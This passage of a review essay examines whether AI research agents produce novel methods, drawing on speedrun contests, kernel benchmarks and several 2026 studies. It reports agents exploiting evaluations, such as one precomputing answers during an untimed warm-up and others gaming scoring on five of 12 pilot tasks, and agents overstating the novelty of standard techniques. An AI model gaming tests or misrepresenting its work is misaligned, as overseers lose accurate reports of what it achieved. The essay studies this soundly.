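This is the most direct evidence from the contest that agents struggle to invent, but poor testing may explain part of it. When the agents tried a new optimizer, they often failed to adjust basic settings, such as the learning rate, that usually need to change with the optimizer. Prime Intellect suspects that they abandoned some good directions as a result, such as the optimizers Shampoo and SOAP in the first round. Both record recipes later used SOAP for some of the matrices, so at least one of the abandoned ideas was useful. An idea nobody has tried would suffer even more from careless testing because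 it has no published settings to copy.

Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, still found methods that worked when a judge allowed only surprising ones. The difference may arise because Chen and colleagues started with models that had obvious faults, which many methods could reduce, while a new idea on the speedrun has to improve on a training recipe that skilled people have already tuned.

### Eighteen models without the internet

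In its August 2026 study, Prime Intellect ran agents powered by 18 models 153 times in total, without internet access. The agents started at 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times and reach an average loss below 3.27859. This threshold is slightly stricter than the target of 3.28 and leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck.

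The best human result was 2,600 steps, although this was still a claim awaiting acceptance. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the best run for each model, including these:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Gap to human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
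| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 2.7 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could be chance. Much of Fable 5's final lead came later, in a run three times as long. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

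None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, though the scores are impressive for agents working without access to anyone else's entries. Almost every model found the winning ideas, which were better ways of rescaling updates, limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end. The models may have read about many of these in training, and those with later knowledge cutoffs could have learned of more recent optimizers.

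GPT-5.5 took part in both studies. It reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's entries, but only 3,234 in August. This suggests that human entries supplied a large part of the May result. The comparison is imperfect because the August run lasted about a day and involved 185 experiments, while the May work had far more time, computing power and human attention. But in the first round in May, before the two agents exchanged notes, Codex had also reached only 3,296 steps.

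### What the better models did differently

The ideas were so similar that the models differed mainly in how well they tested them. Prime Intellect's instructions included a slightly high estimate of the random variation between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of using that estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

In 42 runs the agent also noticed that training the same recipe twice with the same random seed gave slightly different losses, because the processors do not always perform calculations in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent that knows this can test two recipes on the same seed and detect smaller improvements.

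The pass mark allows a rough calculation of how much that could save. If eight runs pass by luck one time in a thousand, a single run must vary by about

0.00141 × √8 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013

where 0.00141 is the margin below the target and 3.09 is the number of standard errors that chance exceeds once in a thousand times. Suppose that the variation within a seed is only 0.0004, and that changing the seed affects both recipes equally. Comparing them on different seeds would then take about ten times as many runs to reach the same precision, since (0.0013/0.0004)² is roughly 10.

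The stronger models also kept revisiting recipes that already worked. Opus 5 returned to a setting it had tuned earlier, and this time the adjustment produced a new record. Kimi K3 deleted two components from a record recipe after a new form of rescaling made them unnecessary. When Fable 5 could no longer find improvements by changing one thing at a time, it tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Returning to one old idea late in the run saved 31 steps. Grok 4.5, by contrast, lost a useful rescaling method twice because of errors in its code.

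Some models also investigated a problem outside the training script. When SOAP produced a very high loss of 4.79, Kimi K3 reproduced the fault on a toy problem and found that the updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error. It traced this to an average that SOAP carried over when changing its coordinate system. Resetting the average reduced the loss to 3.57, still far worse than Muon's 3.31, so Kimi K3 dropped SOAP. This was careful research that required some understanding of how an optimizer works, but its goal was to repair a known method.

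The *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, affects how often models run these side experiments. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness in which models can keep a programming session open and build up their own tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in this harness as in Claude Code. Whether this leads to better methods is uncertain. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with Prime Agent and 2,974 with its developer's own harness, a smaller difference than one would expect between two runs of the same model.

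### Whether the contest leaves room for invention

Prime Intellect left open whether the contest or the models limit novelty, but there is a good case that the contest does. Track 3 rules out most kinds of change, and a 20-step gain counts the same whether it comes from tuning or a discovery, so an agent trying to lower its step count has little reason to take risks. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* takes nearly the opposite view, that starting from a well-tuned version of Muon tests for "genuinely novel optimizer improvements" because simple tuning should achieve little. The August results count against this, since Fable 5 saved 564 steps with familiar ideas.

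But the restrictions of Track 3 cannot be the whole explanation, because people proposed Contra-Muon and several other variants under the same rules within a few weeks. The comparison somewhat favors people, since many of them were working at once and only their successes are visible. Still, these variants, which may be no more original than Muon was, gave the agents ideas that the agents had not come up with themselves.

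The main track has far fewer restrictions, and in October 2026 Herman Brunborg reported cutting its record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. Brunborg noticed that the machine's CPUs were mostly idle during training. The new method uses them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the record time by 83%, slightly more than the 81% cut by all earlier records since January 2025 combined.

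Tables of this kind are decades older than today's language models, and giving a model text to look up is also a standard technique, so this idea too largely recombines known methods. But it was a very large improvement that was still available while agents were adjusting schedules. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 had worked on the same CPUs, but only to feed the model its training data faster. People had also overlooked the idea through nearly a hundred records.

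## Recursive's hashed embeddings and GPU kernels

Four months before Brunborg's record, a research agent had also improved a small model by letting it look up short sequences of tokens. The agent belonged to Recursive, Richard Socher's startup. On 11 June 2026, Socher's company published its results on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Error after five minutes of training, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
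| nanoGPT speedrun | Training time (lower is better) | 79.7 s | 77.5 s |
| SOL-ExecBench | Mean score of 235 GPU kernels (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. The first two gains are both about 2.8%. On the speedrun, that gain corresponds to about 44 hours of skilled work at the rate METR assumed for people. However, the record had nearly halved by October, even before Brunborg's entry. On the kernel benchmark, a score of 1 is the estimated best possible performance, so the system closed 18% of the remaining gap.

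The first benchmark had a strong baseline, the best solution from autoresearch@home, a project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents jointly improve Karpathy's original setup. Recursive removed some minor exploits of the scoring from that solution and averaged its results over ten random seeds, which gave the 0.9372. Recursive's own solution combined many changes, including to the architecture, the optimizer and the compiler settings. One of the biggest gains came from a richer memory for short sequences, which Socher offered as an example of real novelty.

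### How the lookup works

In the attention mechanism, every token has a *key*, which helps determine how much other tokens attend to it, and a *value*, the content they receive when they do. The model normally calculates both from its current internal state. Recursive's system added something to the value:

1. The program takes each token together with the one before it, and also with the two before it.
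2. A *hash function*, a fixed piece of arithmetic that scrambles its input, turns each pair or triple into a row number.
3. The model looks up that row in a table of vectors, which it learns during training like its other weights.
4. A learned *gate* sets how strongly each vector counts.
5. The model adds the results to the token's value.

In simplified form, the new value is

v = Wx + g₂ · P[pair] + g₃ · T[triple]

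where Wx is the ordinary value, P and T are the tables, and g₂ and g₃ are the gates. "York" means something different after "New", and a model without such a table has to spend some of its layers working that out. With the table, it can retrieve a vector for "New York" in one step.

*New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026), an earlier speedrun entry, describes a method for pairs only. It multiplies the current token's number by 36,313 and the previous token's by 27,191, then compares the two products in binary, writing a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they match. The remainder after dividing the result by 251,519 is the row number. Token 1 followed by token 2 gives row 94,597, and the opposite order gives row 22,967, so the model can distinguish the two sequences.

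The contest's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens and therefore about 2.5 billion possible pairs, or roughly 10,000 for every row. Most of those pairs hardly ever occur in real text, and common pairs rarely share a row, so each row is trained mostly on one or two common pairs.

### Where the parts came from

The starting code for the NanoChat benchmark already contained *value embeddings*, which are vectors that the model looks up by token and adds to the values in attention (snimu, 2025, *modded nanogpt value embeddings*). Recursive's system extended the lookup from single tokens to pairs and triples.

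Hashing tokens into a table of learned vectors predates Recursive's work. *Hash Embeddings for Efficient Word Representations* (Svenstrup, Hansen and Winther, 2017) gave each word several hashed vectors and learned how much weight to put on each. Several hashes help because two words that share a row under one hash will probably not share one under another. With 1,000 rows and two independent hashes, the chance that two given words share a row under both is one in a million.

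*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepSeek's Engram in January. Engram has nearly all the features of Recursive's version. It hashes pairs and triples, uses several hashes for each, and controls the result with a gate that compares the retrieved vector with the model's current state. The gate moves towards zero when the two don't fit, for instance because the row belongs mainly to another phrase. Engram lowered the validation loss of a three-billion-weight model from 1.808 to 1.768, and removing the gate was one of the three changes that hurt performance most.

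The main difference is that Engram adds the vectors to the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads and updates, so they can affect everything the model calculates afterwards. Recursive's version adds them to the values, so within that layer they change what a token passes on but not which tokens attend to it.

ClassicLarry's entry, merged into the speedrun's shared code on 20 January, also used the residual stream. ClassicLarry credited the discussion of Engram and the 2017 paper. The entry cut the record by 5.6 seconds, from 104.9 to 99.3. The hashed pairs saved about 5.1 seconds, and a bug fix saved the rest.

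| Source | What the model looks up | Hashed | Where the vector goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svenstrup and colleagues | Single words | Yes | Word representation |
| snimu | Single tokens | No | Attention values |
| Cheng and colleagues | Pairs and triples | Yes | Residual stream |
| ClassicLarry | Pairs | Yes | Residual stream |
| Recursive's system | Pairs and triples | Yes | Attention values |

ClassicLarry had also tried gates, triples and multiple hashes, but simply adding the vectors for pairs worked better. ClassicLarry wrote, "In an execution driven field, negative results are close to meaningless," and still expected that someone would get these extensions to work with the right details.

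Five months later, Recursive's system reported a gain from gated pairs and triples. A contestant had already proposed most of the idea, written code for it and predicted that a better version would succeed, so the method is not esoteric. The agent did useful work in finding a version that succeeded, with the vectors in a different place.

The hardware may have helped as well. The speedrun uses eight processors, which have to exchange updates to the tables, and ClassicLarry identified this communication as the main bottleneck. The NanoChat benchmark runs on one processor, so larger tables add no communication between processors. The same extension could therefore fail in the speedrun and succeed on NanoChat even if the human and the AI had equally good ideas.

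### No exact precedent

Recursive says it knows of no earlier use of this exact variant. The claim may well be right, but it establishes little, because almost any method is unprecedented if described in enough detail. Suppose a designer can look up pairs, triples or both; use one hash, several, or several with learned weights; use no gate, a fixed one or one that depends on context; and add the vectors at the input, in the residual stream or in the values. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 variants. If people have published ten of them, a designer who picks one at random has an 88% chance of picking an unpublished one.

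The clearest difference from Engram is that Recursive puts the vectors in the values, but other researchers were also interested in adding information there. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026), also from June, reviews several methods that feed information about the original token into the values of deeper layers, all with reported improvements. Moving Recursive's tables to the residual stream, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the gain came from their location.

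METR called one speedrun entry, apparently ClassicLarry's, both deep and invented. A critic who accepts that grade cannot consistently dismiss Recursive's version merely because its parts were known. But "adapted" seems the right grade for Recursive's version, because ClassicLarry was the first to bring the idea into the contest, whereas Recursive's system extended an approach that others had already shown to work on closely related models.

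### Starting from a plain model

Recursive also ran its system from a much weaker starting point, an ordinary transformer trained with the AdamW optimizer. The system improved the transformer's result from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the autoresearch@home solution. The company warns that this does not prove the system rediscovered techniques independently, because the underlying models may have learned many public techniques, including those that autoresearch@home used or created.

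The two runs also suggest that the system's best result depended heavily on work that people had already done. The system beat the project by 0.0028 bits per byte when it started from the plain model. Its margin was 0.0263, more than nine times as large, when it started from Karpathy's code, which already contained value embeddings and other design choices. Part of the difference could come from chance or from how long each run lasted.

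### Noise and caution

Two changes to the optimizer have similarly clear ancestors. One adds random noise to the updates and reduces it as training goes on. The idea is that noise early in training can shake a model out of a poor solution, while less noise later lets it settle. Arvind Neelakantan and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2015, adding noise to the gradient with a variance of

σ² = η / (1 + t)^0.55

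at step t, where η sets the initial amount. After 1,000 steps, the typical size of the noise is about 15% of what it was at the start. The name for such gradual reduction, *annealing*, comes from metalworking, and search algorithms have used the principle since the 1980s.

The other change is a "cautious" update for Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. Adam averages over past gradients, so its update to a weight sometimes conflicts with the latest gradient. Kaizhao Liang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an optimizer should skip those updates. Suppose Adam would subtract 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 from three weights, and the latest gradients are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The signs disagree for the second weight, so the cautious version leaves it unchanged and updates only the other two, often by slightly more to compensate. An agent that adds this rule to a training script is importing a published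 technique, or adapting it if the details differ.

### A kernel trick in small numbers

Kernels are harder for outsiders to judge because much of the skill is in arranging familiar arithmetic so that the processor spends less time moving data. One trick multiplies the scale of a normalization step into the next weight matrix.

Many language models use *RMS normalization*. It divides a list of numbers by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size, and multiplies each one by a learned scale. The next layer then multiplies the result by a weight matrix. Take the input (1, 7), the scales (2, 0.5) and a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The root mean square is

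√((1² + 7²) / 2) = 5

so division gives (0.2, 1.4) and scaling gives (0.4, 0.7). The matrix turns this into

1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.8

3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.7 = 4.0

Now multiply the first column of the matrix by 2 and the second by 0.5 beforehand. The new rows are (2, 1) and (6, 2), and the kernel can skip the scaling:

2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.4 = 1.8

6 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.4 = 4.0

The output is the same. The kernel can also leave the division until the end, since (2 × 1 + 1 × 7) / 5 is also 1.8 and (6 × 1 + 2 × 7) / 5 is also 4.0. It can then begin the matrix multiplication before it finishes calculating the root mean square. On a real processor, rounding may change the last digits.

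This trick is routine for specialists, though it might seem ingenious to someone who had never optimized a kernel. Engineers have long merged another kind of normalization into neighbouring weights when preparing image-recognition models for use, and Nils Graef and colleagues published both steps of the trick for language models in 2024 under the name FlashNorm.

The trick can also save or waste time depending on how often the kernel has to change the matrix. For a finished model, it has to do this only once. But if a program supplies new weights every time, changing a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes nearly 17 million extra multiplications, while scaling the inputs directly takes about half a million for 128 tokens.

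### Unfamiliar to whom

Socher's team had no career kernel specialists, so its surprise at a trick would be little evidence that the trick was new to the field. The bound from the earlier formula for expert panels applies only to the population the panel is drawn from. Thirty general AI researchers could all fail to recognise FlashNorm even if every kernel engineer knew it. Asking more general researchers would not help, but asking one kernel engineer might quickly establish that the trick was already known.

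Beating the leaderboard is good evidence of speed, and the team worked with Nvidia, whose benchmark it is, to make sure the kernels did not exploit flaws in the scoring. But a kernel can pass that check using only standard techniques. To assess originality, kernel engineers would have to review the winning programs and say which steps they would have tried themselves, much as the speedrun's maintainer did with the changes made by METR's agents.

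The kernel leaderboard has also changed since June. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes a system that ranked first on three of the benchmark's public boards on 11 November. Its agents received a plain definition of each problem but no reference kernels or official scores. Over a thousand agents worked at once, and a language model chose whether to develop a particular earlier kernel or try a new design.

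Dumoulin compared this search with a control in which a fixed formula chose what to try next, balancing promising kernels against little-tested ones. Given the same time, the language model did better on 35 of 38 problems. Dumoulin attributes its lead to making 2.4 times as many correct attempts. According to Dumoulin, such a search is limited by how quickly it can take reliable measurements.

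## Novelty counted across many research tasks

The methods discussed so far come from a handful of projects, and most of them attracted attention because they scored well or looked unusual, so they don't show how often agents produce something new. Measuring that requires a count across many tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a count from an evaluation that cost about $100,000 in model usage.

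### Sorting 252 solutions

Li and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 36 tasks. Fifteen tasks involved speeding up software, ten were puzzles, seven involved training models and four involved writing GPU programs. The agent started with a working but deliberately poor program and had two to 12 hours to improve it. An automatic test scored the result against the starting version and an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times, and the team analysed the best attempt, which gave 7 × 36 = 252 solutions.

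Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight categories. It received the task, the code changes, and the agent's edit log and journal, but not the expert's solution.

| Category | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Parameter tuning | Changed only settings, such as the learning rate |
| Training signal or data | Changed the training data or what training rewards |
| Structural swap | Replaced a naive method with a textbook one |
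| Stacking | Added several known improvements on top of each other |
| Search and hardcode | Searched for a good answer and wrote it into the program |
| Exploiting the evaluation | Scored well without doing the intended calculation |
| Novel approach | Used a core idea from outside the standard methods for the task |
| Other | Produced something incomplete or impossible to classify |

One task was to speed up a search engine. The standard solution is an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. GPT-5.5 built this index and did little else, so its solution counted as a structural swap. Claude built the same index and added about a dozen smaller improvements, all known, so its solution counted as stacking.

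Stacking was the largest category for every model and covered 111 solutions, or 44.0% of the total. Members of the team reviewed every solution the judge had called novel and kept the label for three, or 1.2% of all solutions. Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new method on the speedrun.

Another 16 solutions, or 6.3%, exploited the evaluation. In one task, the agent had to calculate how many edits it takes to turn one string of characters into another, for a million pairs of strings. Claude worked out how the test generated its pairs, calculated all the answers during an untimed warm-up period, and then looked them up. GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16 exploits, and these made up more than a fifth of its best solutions.

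### The three novel solutions

GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares two numbers without spare bits for intermediate results. It used Fredkin gates, which swap two bits if a third bit is 1, to split up the inputs and later restore them. It combined these gates with algebraic normal form, a standard way of writing logical conditions using only AND and exclusive OR (⊕). For single bits, "a is greater than b" becomes a ⊕ ab, which is 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0.

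Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. Its solution estimates how each part of the picture is moving, shifts the picture accordingly, and then corrects the remaining errors.

LongCat-2.0 had to make an image classifier fail by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored weights. The usual approach uses gradients to search for the most damaging bits. LongCat found that flipping a few bits in the batch normalization layers was enough to disrupt the whole network, because all of the network's signals pass through these layers to be rescaled.

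Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three solutions contains a new technical component, but they consider each agent's view of its task novel. Even that is debatable for the video solution, because video compression has worked similarly for decades, by shifting parts of an earlier frame and storing a correction.

One of the examples of novelty in the judge's instructions was very close to what LongCat did. It described turning a bit-flip attack into a search for the weight whose removal makes the network fail. The judge therefore had help recognising LongCat's solution, and may have missed equally original ones in tasks for which it had no such example.

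None of the three novel solutions came from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which had the highest scores when each model was judged by its best attempts. Three cases are too few to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that novelty is not concentrated in the strongest models. If all seven models were equally likely to produce a novel solution, the chance that all three would come from the other five would be (5/7)³, or about 36%.

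### How much depends on the definition

Li and colleagues told the judge to choose an ordinary category whenever it was unsure, because they considered a false claim of novelty worse than a missed one. They then reviewed only the solutions the judge called novel, so the review could lower the count but not raise it. Novel solutions are probably rare even allowing for this caution. If the process missed three out of every four, the true number would be 12, still less than 5%.

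The treatment of combinations affects the share counted as inventions far more. Under the rules, a stack of known techniques is not novel, however unusual the combination. The share would rise from 1.2% to 45% if every stack counted as an invention, and would fall to zero if an invention had to contain a new component. Neither extreme is sensible, but some of the 111 stacks may be combinations that specialists would not have proposed, and the categories do not separate these from the others.

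The rules are looser than METR's scale of origins in one respect, because they count a technique from another field as novel if people do not normally use it for the task. METR would call such a technique imported or adapted. The weak-to-strong method that estimates the teacher's error rates might have counted as novel under these rules, even though its central idea dates from 1979.

The choice of which solutions to classify also favours conventional methods. Only the best of every three attempts was classified, which excluded 504 attempts, including any that used a new method but scored slightly below a conventional one. Every starting program was also deliberately poor, so an agent could gain a lot from textbook improvements alone.

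People also invent little under those conditions. By METR's count, the speedrun's first 20 records, set while the script was still slow, included only one invention. That is 5%, which is higher than 1.2%, but METR used different rules on a different problem. A fair comparison would require people to attempt the same 36 tasks and the same judge to classify their solutions.

### Standard techniques presented as breakthroughs

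The agents' descriptions do not reliably show what is new. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 20 published benchmarks from 11 scientific fields, with tasks such as forecasting forest carbon and identifying molecules. The agents had 12 hours and eight processors to improve on the best published model. At least one agent succeeded on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by an average of 10.4%. Most of the gains came from familiar steps such as tuning the learning rate, enlarging the model or replacing one network with another.

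In their reasoning, however, the agents routinely presented well-established techniques as creative ideas. Zhong and colleagues call this *novelty miscalibration*. Their example is the cosine learning-rate schedule, which Claude Code treated as a creative breakthrough in several runs. The schedule sets the size of the updates at step t of a run of T steps to

η(t) = ½ · η₀ · (1 + cos(πt/T))

so the updates start at full size, reach half size midway and shrink to nothing at the end. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed it in 2016, and it has long been a default choice.

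Asking an agent for originality achieves less if the agent misjudges how novel its ideas are. An agent that rates a cosine schedule as a breakthrough may treat it as already satisfying an instruction to be bold. Such an agent also cannot reliably filter its own ideas for novelty, at least without searching for precedents.

Zhong and colleagues tried to change the agents' behaviour with three *skills*, short documents that an agent loads at certain points in its work. One contains instructions to search the literature of both machine learning and the scientific field, and to play a "crazy research scientist" who despises hyperparameter tuning. Another explains how to keep the processors busy. The third is a checklist that appears once an hour and includes the question of whether the agent is designing creative experiments or only adjusting settings.

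With the skills, Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and it did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. The average for OpenAI's Codex rose from 4.4% to 8.1%, but it did worse on eight benchmarks, so trying bolder methods may sometimes hurt results. The agents' methods were also more varied and more relevant to the scientific problem.

The best example comes from a benchmark on electricity grids. The score measures how badly a prediction violates the rule that power flowing into each point of the grid must equal power flowing out. Without the skills, Opus added this measure to the training objective and reduced the error by 64.4%. With them, it made the measure the main objective and then used the network's prediction as the starting point for solving the physical equations directly, which reduced the error by 91.0%. This shows more understanding of the problem than another round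 of tuning would. But training networks to satisfy physical equations and giving an equation solver a good first guess are both established methods.

It is unclear whether the skills corrected the miscalibration, because higher scores and more varied methods do not show that an agent got better at telling new ideas from old ones. The main comparison tested all three skills together, so some of the gain may have come from using the processors more efficiently.

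The project also suggests that the number of exploits depends heavily on how researchers set up a test. In a pilot with the original code and data, agents gamed the evaluation on five of 12 tasks. After the team hid the test data and had a separate agent do the scoring, the auditors found no further cases.

### Ideas judged before anyone tries them

Other researchers have studied ideas before anyone tests them in an experiment. In the best-known comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each received $300 to propose one idea about prompting language models within ten days. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the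 human ones, though perhaps slightly less feasible.

The agent had the advantage of generating many ideas and submitting only the ones it ranked highest. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 5%, or roughly 200, were left after it removed near-duplicates.

Two studies from 2025 weakened the result. In one, by Si and colleagues, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either the AI or a person. When reviewers judged the finished work, scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, including on novelty, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher. This suggests that an idea can look original on paper partly because nobody has worked out the details yet.

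Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look specifically for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by AI. The experts found that 24% of the documents closely paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one without acknowledging it. Automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate for catching this. A reviewer who does not know the source would probably rate such an idea as novel, so blind ratings can favour a system that draws on more of the literature than its reviewers know.

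Later results have mostly been less favourable to AI ideas. In the August alignment study, for example, judges that could search for precedents rated the human ideas as more novel than typical agent ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied variety on a much larger scale by generating 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from cryo-electron microscopy to supply chains. They used five language models and five ways of organising the work. Each idea started from five related papers, and in four of the five setups the agent could search for more. In one setup, the agents were told to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

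Tang and Yang turned the text of each idea into an embedding e and measured the breadth of n ideas as the average cosine distance between all pairs:

B = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

The distance is 0 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for two at right angles. The human comparison set contained one of the five starting papers for each idea. The average breadth was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for the human papers. The AI ideas were less broad in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. Ideas from different language models had an average distance of 0.570, which is also lower than for the human papers, so using several models would not close the gap.

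The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five papers they started from. Their average distance from the centre of those papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

The design probably exaggerates both differences. An idea that blends five papers will tend to lie near their middle, and the middles of different groups are closer together than individual papers are. People also cite papers for minor reasons, so some of the later papers may have been about something else. Four of the five models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion weights. But the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the lowest breadth, so a stronger model does not necessarily produce more varied ideas.

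Tang and Yang also found that the AI ideas covered 28.5% of the topics that became popular in the following year, while human papers covered 36.5%. This is a poor test of originality, because an idea that researchers are unlikely to have would also score low on it.

Splitting each idea into a question and a method is more informative. Of the ideas, 10.5% asked a question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% used a method that was absent from them. The second figure may overstate how inventive the agents were, because a method counted as new if it was missing from those five papers, even if it was standard elsewhere. The agents mostly kept the question and brought in a different method, as the agents on the speedrun and alignment tasks did.

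### One run that beat a published method

None of these idea studies required the agents to make their ideas work. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether an agent could both invent a method and make it work. They took five prominent machine-learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's method from its code and asked an agent running on GPT-5 to invent its own. The agent had three attempts per paper. In 14 of the 15 runs, it failed to beat the older methods supplied with the code. In the other run, it beat both those methods and the one the researchers had removed.

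The task was to explain the predictions of a model that classifies *time series*, such as readings from motion sensors, by showing which readings mattered most. The supplied code included Integrated Gradients, a method that gradually changes a blank input into the real one and adds up how much each reading affects the prediction along the way. The agent made three main changes:

- It explained the margin between the predicted class and the strongest alternative, z₁ − z₂, where the z values are the model's scores for the two classes. A reading that raises both scores equally then counts for nothing, because it does not help the model choose between them.
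- It averaged the results over several slightly noisy copies of the input.
- It dropped negative contributions.

The test scores an explanation by replacing the readings that the explanation marks as important and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. The agent's method beat the published method on one of the benchmark's two main measures. When the replacements were average values, the agent's method scored 0.589 and the published method scored 0.463. When they were zeros, the best of the agent's three runs scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the older method supplied with the code (0.573).

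Garikaparthi and colleagues describe the method as novel and complementary to the published one. The exact combination may be new, but Integrated Gradients and averaging over noisy copies both date from 2017, and explaining why a model preferred one class to another is a familiar aim. The other two runs on this task shared the winning run's basic idea, using variants of Integrated Gradients with a margin. Garikaparthi and colleagues say the winning run stood out because the agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from mistakes.

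The lack of variety was even clearer on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones. In more than 20 runs, every method combined LoRA adapters with a penalty for changing important weights. The agents gave these methods different names, such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, which made them look more varied than they were.

The agent that Garikaparthi and colleagues tested had at least as much trouble carrying out ideas as coming up with them. When they told it the central idea of the published method, it still usually fell short of the published result, often because of bugs or because it ran out of time.

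### Research questions without a score

Newer agents are much better at engineering, but this has not been enough on questions with no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced *shadow evaluations*, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

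The team used two papers, one on the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and one on detecting when the data given to a tabular model differ from its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for processors.

The authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The personas paper received 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark, and the other paper received 2, which equalled its best. The written comments were harsher, and the reviewer of the second paper found no original positive contribution in it. The authors objected mainly to poorly chosen data and to conclusions that did not follow from the experiments.

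Both authors said that the agent's first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. This comparison is close to the expert-panel test for an esoteric method, but it was informal because the authors judged the similarity after reading the agent's work.

The agents did worse once those first ideas failed. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then argued that no signal inside the model could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the authors later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the human reviewers,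 said that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

The personas agent did produce one result that interested the authors. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the study's design.

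The team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex to check whether the software around the model was responsible for the earlier result. This agent found a real dataset to test on, which was an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days. It used most of the money to try different hypotheses and had little left to test the best one properly. It also ended with a negative result and no new method.

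## Algorithms and proofs that specialists had not found

The best evidence that AI systems can invent comes from mathematics and the theory of algorithms. Computers can check many of the results exactly, and specialists have worked on the open problems for years, so it is easier to establish that a result is correct and new. But a new result may not involve a new technique. Standard techniques can lead to an unexpected result, meaning one that contradicts what specialists believed. A proof can also confirm what everyone expected while using an unfamiliar technique, which contains a step that specialists did not know.

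### A learning rule that no person wrote

Another strong example comes from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, for instance by playing a video game for points. An *update rule* determines how the program's weights change after each stretch of play. Most human-designed rules make the program learn a *value function*, an estimate of the total reward it can expect from its current situation.

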